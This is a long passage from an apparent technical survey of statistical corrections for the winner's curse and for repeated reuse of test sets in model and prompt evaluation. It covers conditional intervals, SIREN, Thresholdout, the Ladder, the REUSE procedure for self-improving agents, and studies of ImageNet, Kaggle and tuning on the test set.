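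However, estimating the slope takes a lot of data. A study that measures many thousands of genetic variants has enough, but a team with sixteen prompts doesn't, especially at the top of the range, where the winner is. And if all the prompts were tested on the same unusually easy questions, the whole histogram is too far to the right, which neither method corrects.

### Taking the victory into account

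Andrews and colleagues estimate the winner's true performance from its score, taking into account that it won. Suppose the winner scored 88 and the runner-up scored 84. The winner had to score above 84 to win, so its score comes from a bell curve with everything below 84 cut off. Their estimate is the true performance for which 88 would be the median of this truncated curve. The estimate is *median-unbiased*, meaning it is too high half of the time and too low the other half.

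When the errors are independent, the correction depends only on the winner's lead over the runner-up, not on the number of other candidates or their average score. With 4 points of noise and a winning score of 88, the method gives the following results.

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 87.9 | 78.5 to 95.8 |
| 84 | 86.7 | 72.3 to 95.7 |
| 86 | 83.7 | 58.0 to 95.2 |
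| 87 | 77.7 | 28.7 to 94.2 |

With a lead of 8 points, the method hardly changes anything. With a lead of 1 point, it moves the estimate below the pool average and makes the interval so long that it is almost useless, because a score just above the cut-off suggests that true performance is low but gives little evidence of how low. In a pool like the example's, the top two scores are about 2 points apart on average, so long intervals are common. Zrnic and Fithian cite a proof that the expected length of these intervals is infinite.

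The conditional interval provides a stronger guarantee than the others. Among only the repetitions in which prompt seven won, it contains prompt seven's true performance 95 percent of the time. A simultaneous interval is correct 95 percent of the time across all winners, but it may be wrong in most of the rare cases when a poor candidate wins.

Andrews and colleagues also propose a *hybrid* interval, which lacks this guarantee but has a limited length. They first compute a very wide simultaneous interval, then do the conditional calculation assuming that the truth lies inside it. In the example, a wide interval that is correct 99.5 percent of the time extends 14.4 points either side, so the hybrid interval can't go below 73.6 percent. In simulations with 50 candidates, the hybrid interval had a shorter median length than the simultaneous interval, however far the best candidate was ahead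 of the others.

These corrections can change a conclusion. Andrews and colleagues applied them to an experiment that tested several offers to match charitable donations. Their corrected estimates for the most successful offer were below the lower end of the conventional confidence interval.

The conditional and hybrid methods require approximately normal errors and a good estimate of how the candidates' errors vary together. The errors are usually close enough to normal when each score is an average over hundreds of questions, and evaluators can estimate how they vary together from a record of which questions each candidate got right.

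### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues developed a procedure called SIREN for prompts and programs that an automatic tuner has produced. It combines repeated splitting with a softer way of choosing:

1. The team finishes tuning and freezes a shortlist of candidates. It also needs a pool of evaluation items that the tuner never used.
2. It randomly splits this pool into a scoring half and a held-out half.
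3. It scores every candidate on the scoring half and turns the scores into weights with a *softmax* function. A candidate with score s, between 0 and 1, gets a weight proportional to exp(s/τ). A small value of τ gives nearly all the weight to the top scorer, while a large one spreads it out.
4. It takes the candidates' scores on the held-out half and averages them using these weights. The result is what the team could expect if it deployed one candidate at random, with the weights as probabilities.
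5. It repeats the last three steps with new splits (ten in the experiments) and averages the results.
6. It calculates a confidence interval with a *bootstrap*, a method that estimates uncertainty by simulating new samples from the existing data.

This bootstrap gives an interval without rerunning the tuner. The team first works out how much each item affects the final estimate. An item affects it directly when it is in the held-out half, and through the weights when it is in the scoring half. The team then subtracts the average contribution from each item's contribution, multiplies each difference by a random number from a bell curve, and adds up the results. It does this 2,000 times, and the spread of the totals gives the interval. Every model and tuning budget gets the same random number for the same item, so the team can also compare them.

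Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions in MMLU-Pro. They used eleven open-weight models, four tuning budgets and two tuners, random search and DSPy (a software library for optimising prompts). For each combination, they calculated a reference value by averaging the result of the softmax rule over 100,000 random splits of the same data. The table below shows the average difference from this reference, in points, for three ways of reporting a result.

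| Questions and tuner | Top score on the whole pool | Top scorer on one half, scored on the other | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

SIREN is very close to the reference, but the reference comes from SIREN's own softmax rule. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1, which makes the weights almost equal. If one prompt scores 40 percent and another 30, their weights are 52.5 and 47.5 percent. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average performance, and a team that deploys the top scorer should expect to do better.

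The middle column averages ten splits and never scores a candidate on the items used to choose it, so it has no winner's curse. It is still as much as 2.25 points above the reference. The top score on the whole pool is only 0.7 to 0.9 points above the middle column, and part of that gap may come from choosing on twice as many items. So the winner's curse in these experiments was probably less than one point, and the rest of the difference between the top score and the reference came from comparing two ways of choosing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes the two effects, and they report a separate analysis that compares each method with its own target.

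The same problem affects the finding that SIREN changes deployment decisions. SIREN agreed with the reference on whether tuning had improved on the default prompt in 167 of 176 cases, and the top score agreed in 109. In one case where the top score disagreed, the model Yi-1.5 got 19.6 percent in mathematics with the default prompt. After tuning, the reference value was 19.3 and the top score was 21.4, but the ten-split result, which has no winner's curse, was 21.1. The best tuned prompt may well have been a real improvement, even though the shortlist as a whole was not.

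A smaller τ would bring SIREN closer to what teams do, but its theory requires smooth selection. If the rule picks only the top scorer and two candidates are nearly tied, a single item can change the choice and make the estimate jump. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, intervals for this all-or-nothing rule contained the true value as little as 89.8 percent of the time, compared with at least 93.7 percent for softmax. The theory also treats the shortlist as fixed. Another run of the tuner might produce a different shortlist, and SIREN's interval doesn't account for that uncertainty.

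### Matching the correction to the question

No single correction can be right for every target. In the earlier example with three models, the average regret was 1.5 points, so an estimate that is unbiased for the winner's true score must be, on average, 1.5 points below the best model's true score.

Berman and colleagues compared corrections in simulated experiments with two versions of a product and 20 to 100 participants. When the versions were equally good, cross-fitting had the least bias, and a single split gave the most reliable intervals. When the versions differed moderately, cross-fitting still had the least bias when estimating the winner's own performance, but a bootstrap correction was better for estimating the truly best version's performance. The hybrid method gave good intervals for the winner, and their own new method gave good intervals for the best version. When the difference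 was large, the uncorrected average worked best for every purpose.

Cross-fitting often has the least bias, but it leads to more regret than choosing on all the data. Corrections also make estimates more variable. A company testing whether a new version beats its current one may therefore find an unbiased estimate too uncertain to justify a switch.

The bootstrap correction they tested differs from SIREN's. It draws new samples from the existing data, picks a winner in each, and measures how far the winner's new score exceeds that candidate's original score. The average excess is the estimated overstatement. The method corrects too little when candidates are close, because it treats the original scores as the truth, and those scores are more spread out than the true performances. In the example with sixteen prompts, it would remove about 4.7 of the 6.3 points of overstatement. If the prompts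 were all equally good, it would remove 71 percent.

Subtracting an estimate of the overstatement based on the number of candidates can make the winner's score too low. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* compared six ways of reporting the score of the best of many prompts. Most of the prompts were near-copies, so a correction based on their actual number was far too large, and worse than no correction. A correction based on the effective number of candidates had the lowest average squared error, or tied for the lowest.

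The table below compares the main options.

| Correction | What it estimates | What it needs or costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test of the winner | The winner's true performance | New items from the same source | The result influences the choice, or the judge repeats its errors |
| Single split | The true performance of the candidate chosen on part of the data | A less reliable choice and a wider interval | There are few items |
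| Cross-fitting or nested cross-validation | The average result of the procedure, with slightly less data | Repeated choices, or a complete search for each part | Someone reads it as the score of one candidate, or the candidates were written using all of the data |
| Simultaneous interval | A range for the winner and for the best candidate | A wider interval (11.8 points instead of 7.8 in the example) | The noise estimate is wrong; the centre is always too high |
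| Zoom correction | The same range, but narrower if some candidates are far behind | A limit on the size of the errors | It gives little or no benefit when candidates are close |
| Shrinkage or Tweedie's formula | The winner's true performance | Enough candidates to estimate how much they differ | The pool is small, or (for simple shrinkage) not bell-shaped |
| Conditional interval | The winner's true performance, given which candidate won | Normal errors with known correlations | The top two are close, which makes the interval extremely long |
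| Hybrid interval | The winner's true performance, on average across winners | The same as the conditional interval | An unlikely candidate wins by luck |
| SIREN | The average result of a softmax choice from a fixed shortlist | A separate evaluation pool | The team deploys the top scorer, or wants to know what another search would produce |

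## Repeated use of one test set, and holdouts designed for it

Teams often score a system, change it in response, and score the new version on the same items. This adaptive reuse can overstate performance far more than picking the best of a fixed list, because a team can combine many changes that each raised the score slightly by chance into one candidate.

### Candidates fixed in advance

Suppose a team writes down k candidates before scoring any of them on n independent test items. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that one candidate's score differs from its true performance by more than a margin ε. Multiplying this chance by k, as in the Bonferroni correction, covers all the candidates. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the combined bound:

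probability that some score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this probability to 5 percent gives

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

With 10,000 items, the margin is 1.4 points for a single candidate, 2.3 points for 1,000 candidates and 3.0 points for a million. It scales as √(log k / n) for k candidates and n items, so a fixed list of candidates can be very long before its scores become useless.

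### A majority vote of random guessers

Suppose that a test has 10,000 yes/no questions and that coin flips decided the correct answers. Nobody can do better than 50 percent on new questions of this kind. A participant submits 1,000 lists of random answers and sees the score of each. The scores have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so the best list scores about 51.6 percent.

The participant then reverses every answer in each list that scored below 50 percent, so a list that scored 49.3 percent now scores 50.7. They build one more list by taking the majority answer to each question across all 1,000 lists. This new list scores about 60 percent.

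After the reversals, the lists are right 50.4 percent of the time on average, so on a typical question about 504 of the 1,000 lists are right instead of 500. The number of correct votes has a standard deviation of about 16 across questions. The four extra votes raise the average by a quarter of a standard deviation, which makes the majority right on 60 percent of the questions.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | True performance |
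|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

As long as k is well below n, the vote's overstatement is about √(k/n)/π, so it grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the best single list's score barely improves. The 2.3-point margin for 1,000 candidates doesn't cover the vote, which was not on the original list of candidates because the participant could build it only after seeing the scores. All the other submissions were fixed in advance, so a single adaptive step is enough to cause this overstatement.

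Blum and Hardt use a slightly weaker version that discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them. They simulated it on a leaderboard like those of Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. Of 12,000 random labels, 4,000 determined the public score, and the participant didn't need to know which ones. The final submission scored much better than chance on those 4,000 labels but stayed at about 50 percent on the other 8,000.

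Rounding the scores is a poor defence, because the attack works even when the published scores are off by as much as 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places at the time, which introduces a far smaller error.

Something similar can happen by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) cites a simulation by the statistician David Freedman. He selected the variables that seemed related to an outcome, then ran a regression on them with the same data. The regression found significant relationships although none existed. A team makes the same mistake if it merges fifty prompt edits because each gained a fraction of a point on the same test set.

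A perfect defence is probably impossible because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure can accurately answer many more than n² adaptively chosen questions about n items. The procedures below avoid this limit by answering fewer questions or revealing less in each answer.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. It needs a training set, which the team may inspect freely, and a holdout set, which only the procedure can access. It also needs values for a threshold T (such as 1 point), a noise level σ and a budget B.

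1. The team submits a candidate, and the procedure computes its average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It checks whether the gap between these scores exceeds T plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is small, it returns the training score. The team learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
4. If the gap is large, it returns the holdout score plus random noise and reduces the budget by one.
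5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. A returned holdout score gets noise of scale σ. The threshold gets two noise terms, one of scale 2σ that is redrawn only after a large gap and one of scale 4σ that is redrawn at every query.

Suppose the participant with 1,000 random lists faces Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points and little noise, and the training and holdout sets each have 10,000 questions. A random list's training and holdout scores usually differ by less than a point, so the procedure nearly always returns the training score. The participant can still use the training scores to build a majority vote, which will score 60 percent on the training set but only about 50 percent on the holdout set. Because this 10-point gap exceeds the threshold, the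 procedure returns a number close to 50 and deducts one from the budget.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem in an experiment modelled on Freedman's, using synthetic data whose labels were unrelated to any variable. An analyst used the holdout set to help select variables, built a classifier from them and checked it on the same holdout set. The classifier appeared to beat chance on an ordinary holdout set, but Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to its true accuracy.

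The proof that Thresholdout works relies on *differential privacy*, a concept developed to protect individuals in databases. A procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one item in its data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. For Thresholdout, ε is 2B/(σn), which depends on the budget B but not on the total number of queries.

Privacy prevents overfitting because it limits how much the team's choice can depend on any single item. If someone replaced one holdout item with a fresh one, the team would choose each candidate with almost the same probability. The chosen candidate must therefore do about as well on the holdout items as on fresh ones. For scores between 0 and 1, the expected overstatement is at most e^ε − 1, so an ε of 0.01 limits it to about 1 percentage point. This limit holds whatever the team does with the answers, because any calculation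 based only on private answers is also private.

The number of queries Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of the queries overfit. But its guarantee can require a very large holdout set. Suppose a team wants to score 1,000 candidates, ten of which overfit, with 95 percent confidence that every score is within 5 points of the truth. The constants in the proof then require about 69 million holdout items, compared with about 2,100 if all the candidates were fixed in advance. Far fewer items may be enough in practice because the proof covers the worst case, but the team would then be relying on experience rather than the theorem.

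*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) derives confidence bounds for Thresholdout from its settings. The error bound includes the threshold, because the procedure can return a training score that differs from the holdout score by about that much. Thresholdout also works poorly with models that memorise their training data. They score close to 100 percent on the training set, so the gap between training and holdout scores would exceed the threshold on nearly every query and use up the budget.

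### Counting what the feedback can reveal

Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument based on *description length*, the number of bits needed to write down all the feedback a team has received. If the feedback fits into b bits, there are at most 2^b different versions of it. Once the training data and random seeds are fixed, each version leads the team to one particular candidate. The candidate that the team ends up with is therefore on a list of 2^b candidates that doesn't depend on the test items, even though nobody ever writes the list down. The formula for fixed candidates applies to the whole list:

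ε = √((b × ln 2 + ln 40) / 2n)

Ten bits of feedback allow 1,024 possible candidates, so the margin on 10,000 items is 2.3 points, the same as for about 1,000 fixed candidates. The majority vote uses 1,000 bits, one per list, recording whether it scored above or below half. Its margin is 18.7 points, well above the actual overstatement of 10 points.

*The Price of Choosing Examples* (Li and Long, 2026) derives a related bound for prompts that contain examples chosen from a data store. If the final prompt carries I nats of information about the data (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and the score is an average over n items, the expected overstatement is at most √(I/(2n)). For the best of 1,000 fixed candidates on 10,000 items, the bound is 1.9 points, close to the 1.6 points in the random-guessing example.

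Li and Long also show that no bound based only on information can be much tighter, because a search that tries about e^I prompts and keeps the luckiest overstates the score by nearly this much. In their accounting, information accumulates over successive rounds of editing, but a final test on fresh items adds none.

A long series of answers can have a short description if nearly all the answers are the same. To record fifty yes/no answers of which three are "yes", it is enough to write down the positions of those three. Dwork and colleagues use this in a second procedure, SparseValidate, which lets an analyst ask any yes/no question about the holdout set, such as whether a classifier's accuracy reaches 80 percent. The holdout set stays valid for many questions if the answers rarely reveal overfitting.

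### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt apply the same idea to competition leaderboards. Their procedure, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by more than a fixed step, and rounds the published score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so the participant can't tell whether the new submission was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

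With a step of 5 points, a score can rise only about twenty times between 0 and 100 percent. A record of when the score rose and what it rose to is enough to describe all the feedback. The worst-case error therefore grows very slowly with the number of submissions k, and is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). No procedure can achieve an error below the order of √(log k / n), even for candidates fixed in advance.

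The Ladder guarantees only that the published score is close to the true performance of the best submission so far. It avoids the cryptographic limit because it doesn't give an accurate score for every submission.

The Ladder's guarantee is weak for moderate numbers of submissions. With 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the best choice of step gives a margin of about 16 points at 95 percent confidence, which is more than the 10 points the majority vote gains on an ordinary leaderboard with as many submissions. With a million submissions, the Ladder's margin rises only to 19 points, while a participant on an ordinary leaderboard could recover nearly all the answers.

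Blum and Hardt also designed a version that doesn't require choosing a step. It publishes a score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They call this significance test a heuristic because it treats submissions as independent of the data and doesn't adjust for repeated testing.

In the simulated attack, this version overstated performance by no more than the best of the random lists would be expected to gain by luck. Each published improvement raises the score that the next one must beat. Even if no minimum improvement is required, 1,000 random lists set a new record only seven or eight times on average, so the participant has very few useful lists to combine.

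The researchers then reran a real Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. In the final top ten, only the teams in sixth and eighth place swapped positions. Little overfitting had occurred in this competition, so the result shows only that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest.

The protection also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls, so ten accounts require about ten times as many items.

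### One bit per query

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce the feedback to a single bit. When an AI research agent trains and submits a model, the procedure returns only whether that model beat the best one so far by any margin. The researchers set limits on the number of queries and the number of improvements before the search starts, and the search ends when it reaches either limit.

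Suppose the limits are 50 queries and seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to compare it with. By the time of the j-th improvement, the agent has seen j "yes" answers, and the first of them was certain. The other j − 1 can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 queries, so the number of possible transcripts is at most

N = (49 choose j − 1)

For each possible transcript, imagine running the agent and feeding it those answers, whatever the test set would actually have said. With the training data and random seeds fixed, this always produces the same model. The result is a list of N models that don't depend on the test items, and the real model is one of them. The margin is

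ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the permitted chance of error for this improvement. Dividing a total of 5 percent equally among the seven improvements gives the following margins for 5,000 test items.

| Improvement | Possible transcripts | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

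All seven margins hold simultaneously with 95 percent confidence. If the agent saw its exact score after each query, the same counting argument would give a margin of about 20 points for the final model. The actual overstatement might be small in both cases, but the team could guarantee much less if the agent saw exact scores.

The margins assume the worst case, an accuracy near 50 percent. Bertran and colleagues narrow the interval for scores close to 100 percent, which vary less. For a model with 94 percent accuracy at the seventh improvement, the interval runs from 2.5 points below the score to 2.0 points above it. Their agents found models about as good with the single bit as with full scores.

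### REUSE

An interval for accuracy doesn't guarantee that each accepted change was an improvement. With a margin of 4 points, a model that scores half a point higher than its predecessor could easily be worse. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, address this with REUSE, a procedure for agents that repeatedly modify themselves. With 95 percent confidence, every change REUSE accepts during an entire run is a real improvement on new tasks.

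In each round, the agent proposes K modified versions of the current system. REUSE runs them on a fixed evaluation set and reports only which version it accepted, if any. The agent never sees the scores or which tasks a version failed. It can use separate development data freely.

REUSE compares each new version with the current system on the tasks where one passes and the other fails. If the new version is no better, it should win at most half of these. REUSE calculates the probability that flipping a fair coin would produce at least as many wins, and accepts the version only if this probability is extremely small. If several versions pass this test, it takes the one with the largest measured gain.

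The required probability comes from an *error budget* that covers every history the search could have had. Before round t, with p changes already accepted, there are (t − 1 choose p) ways to choose the rounds in which this happened and K^p ways to choose the winning versions. Each of these histories leads to K new comparisons. From a total error α, each comparison receives

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × (t − 1 choose p) × K^(p+1)]

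The first two factors keep the total budget at or below α across all rounds and numbers of accepted changes. The other factors divide the budget among the possible histories and the proposed versions. Half of δ goes to the test and half to a lower bound on the gain.

Suppose the agent proposes eight versions per round, α is 5 percent, and a new version and the current system differ on 100 of 2,000 tasks. In the first round, the new version has to win 67 of the 100, a measured gain of 1.7 points. In round 100, after three accepted changes, it has to win 89, a gain of 3.9 points. The smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about √(2d × ln(2/δ) / n), where d is the share of tasks on which the two systems differ.

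Sun and colleagues prove that the rising standard is necessary, at least for a broad class of rules that accept a version when its test statistic exceeds a threshold. Their proof uses an attack that resembles the majority vote. The attacker adds a small random component to each real improvement. If the procedure accepts the improvement, the attacker learns that the random component probably also looked good on the evaluation set. After enough acceptances, the attacker combines these components into a version that has no real advantage but passes the test. If the threshold grows too slowly, the attack succeeds almost every time.

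#### How it performed

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a forest-cover data set. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed changes to a small classifier for 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 30 times for each rule. They measured the true gains on 50,000 separate examples and called an accepted change false if its gain there was zero or negative. The table shows the results with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples.

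| Rule for accepting a change | True final gain (points) | Accepted changes per run | False changes, all runs | Overstatement of final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if better than the current system | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 of 390 | 0.43 |
| Separate 5 percent test for each version | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 of 193 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni correction for 1,600 comparisons | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 of 38 | 0.21 |
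| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 of 97 | 0.05 |

REUSE accepted no false changes, but its final system was no better than the simplest rule's. The simplest rule accepted many slightly harmful changes, the worst of which lost 0.89 points, but the useful changes it accepted made up for them. With 10,000 evaluation examples, both rules reached 7.19 points, and the simple rule still accepted 71 false changes. On this task, REUSE let the team trust each step but did not produce a better classifier.

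The experiment also doesn't show that adaptive reuse caused the false changes. The Bonferroni rule doesn't correct for adaptive dependence, yet it accepted no false changes with either evaluation set. Even a simple 5 percent test removed nearly all the false changes, so most of them probably came from accepting tiny gains without any test.

REUSE also searched differently from the other rules. It first built up changes on 20,000 development examples and submitted a version for evaluation only when it looked clearly better there. In a follow-up with ten new runs, it submitted only about four versions per run. Submitting rarely, and one version at a time, keeps the threshold for acceptance low. After three accepted changes, the fourth submission has to win only 70 of 100 tasks on which the results differ. A variant that submitted a version in every round accepted no false changes with 2,000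 examples, but it accepted only one change per run.

The different search probably also affected the final gains. Four of the 30 REUSE runs gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, while no run under any other rule gained more than 7.44. The remaining 26 REUSE runs averaged 6.5 points, about half a point less than the simple rule.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used a weak development screen with only 500 examples. When they removed the test on the evaluation set, the search accepted six false changes in ten runs. With the test, the search rejected all nine submitted versions that were not improvements, so the test was useful when the screening was poor.

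REUSE can also certify a minimum total gain. With 2,000 examples, the true gain was 7.0 points. Adding the lower limits for each accepted change certified an average of only 0.9 points, while comparing the final system directly with the original certified 3.1. With 10,000 examples, the direct comparison certified 5.3 of 7.2 points. Both kinds of certificate were correct in all 60 runs.

The one-bit ladder's bound accounts for the information in the acceptance decisions, although Sun and colleagues list it among methods that don't. The ladder differs from REUSE mainly in giving an interval for each record-setting model's accuracy, rather than a guarantee that each accepted change is better than what it replaced.

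### What the guarantees cost and what voids them

Repeated use eventually makes an evaluation set unreliable. With 5,000 items, the one-bit ladder has a margin of 4.7 points after seven improvements in 50 queries. After 50 improvements in 1,000 queries, the margin would be 14 points, and reducing it to 4.7 would require a set of about 45,000 items.

Teams also can't learn from a single bit which tasks failed or whether a rejected idea nearly worked. They need separate development data for that, so they have to divide their items between development and the holdout.

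The guarantees also require that no information about the test items reaches the search except the feedback the procedure counts. A log file with the exact scores, an error message about a particular item or a developer who reads the test questions would break this condition. So would a language model pretrained on the test data. Bertran and colleagues therefore banned pretrained models on tasks where their training data might overlap with the test set, but they couldn't rule out that the agent itself had memorised some items. Test data collected after the agent's training ended would be safer.

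The count of possible transcripts is wrong if a team chooses the limits on queries and improvements after seeing the transcript, so the limits have to be set before the search starts. Restarting a search also makes the count wrong. A team that runs ten searches on one test set and reports the best has to count the histories of all ten, especially if it used earlier results to plan later searches.

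Like an ordinary held-out test, these procedures cover only new items from the same source and don't correct a judge's repeated errors.

The alternative is to use fresh items for every decision. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes this for agents that modify themselves. The agent's developers freeze each candidate, test it on new items and never use those items to confirm a later candidate. Lonkar also draws a second fresh sample for each candidate to check the automated judge against a more reliable one, since changing an agent can change how accurately the judge scores it. So far, only a simulation supports the proposal.

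Fresh items allow full feedback after each decision, but this approach requires many items. If a team splits 5,000 items into 50 batches of 100 and uses each batch once, each score has a margin of 19.5 points. The one-bit ladder answers 50 queries on the same 5,000 items with a margin of at most 4.7 points for the models it keeps. Fresh batches are practical mainly when new items are easy to produce, for example when a program can generate the tasks and check the answers.

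## Why heavily reused benchmarks have misled less than theory allows

In theory, a team that sees enough exact scores from one test set can push its results far above its true performance. Researchers have reused popular benchmarks in this way for years. Hundreds of published results, and probably thousands of unpublished trials, rely on the same 50,000 images from ImageNet, which tests whether a model can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. If those images had yes/no labels, a majority vote over 5,000 random submissions would overstate accuracy by about 10 points. But the overstatements researchers have measured are mostly below 2 points.

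### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories. They took images from the same sources as the original sets and followed the original labelling procedures as closely as they could, then tested published models from about a decade of research.

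Every model's accuracy fell on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and those with higher original scores tended to lose less.

| Benchmark and model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
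| ImageNet, early neural network (AlexNet) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Chance can't explain drops this large, since 10,000 new ImageNet images measure accuracy to within about 1 point. Overfitting to the old images is also an unlikely explanation. It should have hurt later models more, since they had more opportunity to benefit from earlier test results, but later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones.

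The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. To test this, they made three versions of the new ImageNet test from one pool of correctly labelled photographs. The versions differed in how often paid workers had picked the images as examples of their category. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version with the images picked least often and 2.1 points higher on the version with those picked most often.

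Each additional point of accuracy on the original test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new test for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. Much of this widening, which is the opposite of what overfitting would produce, is a ceiling effect. Scores near 100 percent are squeezed together, and a harder test spreads them out. Converting each accuracy to a position on a bell curve removes this effect. The gap between the two CIFAR-10 models in the table is then 0.94 standard deviations on both tests, while the ImageNet gap shrinks slightly, from 0.79 to 0.74. Progress on the old tests was therefore almost entirely real. The small loss on ImageNet could come from overfitting or from a wider range of difficulty in the new images.

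The experiment can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount. If reuse had raised all the old scores by 2 points, the new tests would just have seemed 2 points harder. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and note that detecting such inflation would probably require a new test set drawn from exactly the same source as the old one.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

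Kaggle's competitions come close to such a test. The platform usually splits each test set at random into a public part, used for the scores participants see during the competition, and a private part, used to determine the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions. Each had at least 1,000 submissions, and one had more than 35,000.

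The public and private scores usually agreed closely. The highest-scoring submissions showed more signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically less than 1 point of accuracy. Most of the competitions with large gaps had a very small test set or a split that was not random. One of them used only 400 items for the public score and 100 for the private one. The researchers suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally move together, although with considerable variance and some large gaps.

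The private score determines who wins a Kaggle competition, so participants have a good reason not to chase the public score. A company that publishes its score on a public benchmark doesn't have that incentive.

### Tuning directly on the test set

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of choosing hyperparameters using the test set, which textbooks forbid. Hyperparameters are the settings that control training, such as how strongly the model adjusts to each batch of examples. Researchers are supposed to choose them using a validation set and use the test set only for the final score.

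The experiment covered five benchmarks, with eight types of model on each. The researchers did 30 runs for each model type on each benchmark. In each run, they made a new random split of the data and trained 30 models with randomly drawn settings, for a total of 36,000 models. From each run's 30 models, they picked the one with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, then compared the test scores of the two.

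The average difference between the two winners' test scores directly measures the winner's curse. The validation and test sets were random halves of the same leftover data, so the winners chosen on each were equally good on average. The test score was unbiased for the winner chosen on validation data but inflated for the winner chosen on test data.

The table gives averages over the eight model types. The fourth column applies the formula for equally good candidates with independent errors.

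| Benchmark | Test items | Overstatement (points) | Formula for 30 equal candidates | Run-to-run standard deviation | Runs with no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 509 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 26% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 736 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 41% |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 750 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 13% |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 20% |
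| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 48% |

The overstatement was a quarter to a half of what the formula gives, because the candidates differed in quality and answered the same items. In many runs there was no difference, nearly always because the same model won on both sets.

Fregonara and colleagues found a statistically significant gain for all 40 combinations of benchmark and model type. Significance was easy to reach, because the winner on the test set can never have a lower test score than a winner chosen any other way, and with their method a gain in any four of the 30 runs is enough.

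The gain was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation in 20 of 24 cases on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and MRPC, and in 15 of 16 on the other two benchmarks. Someone who saw a single result could hardly tell the gain from a lucky split. However, the gain persists in an average over many runs, where luck cancels out.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers also scored both kinds of winner on the new test set that Recht and colleagues built. The models chosen on the original test data averaged 86.12 percent and those chosen on validation data averaged 86.16 percent, so the advantage of choosing on test data had disappeared.

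The study's design leaves out several things that could make overfitting worse. Random search draws each setting without looking at earlier scores, so a lucky score can't influence later choices. Each run tried only 30 settings, and the study doesn't measure any overfitting that accumulates when many teams reuse one test set for years. When the researchers repeated the experiment for one model type with 100 settings and larger data sets, 16 of 30 runs showed no difference, compared with 17 before.

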